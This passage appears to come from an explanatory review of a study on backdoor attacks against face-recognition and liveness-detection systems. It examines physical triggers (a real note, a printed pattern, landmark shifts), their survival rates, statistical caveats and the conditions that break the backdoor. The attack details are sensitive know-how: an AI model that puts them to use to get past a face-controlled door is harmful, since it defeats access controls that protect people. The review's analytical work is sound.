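| Real note, photographs from the same day | about 70% |
| Real note, photographs from different days | about 20% |

The researchers attribute the drop between days to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a door controlled by face recognition, because an insider would usually enrol on one day and the attacker would arrive on another.

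These figures are rough. Each day had just over 50 pairs of photographs. If the pairs were independent, a result of 70% would have a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. But the pairs share people, so the effective sample could be as small as five, which would widen the interval to about 30% to 93%. The paper also gives no match rate for a clean extractor tested with the same note.

The backdoor stopped working when a hand covered two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed it out with a pen, or when squeezing it made the lighting uneven. Small dots drawn on the note had no effect.

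A physical test can give a higher result than a digital one. If the 70% accounts for rejections by the liveness model, as the definition of the survival rate requires, AENet must have accepted at least 70% of the faces with a real note. It accepted only 20.5% of those with a digital noise patch. The pasted patch may have looked more like a spoof than the real note did.

The attack that makes the system mistake a pattern for a face also worked better when the pattern was printed. The survival rate was above 95% when the insider and the attacker showed the same printed pattern, compared with 58.1% for the best patch version on digital images with MobileNetV1, AENet and MobileFaceNet. The landmark attack was less reliable with a printed trigger, as the landmarks flickered between their correct and shifted positions. The researchers did not calculate a survival rate for this test, so there is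 no physical result to compare with the 93.4% from the digital test.
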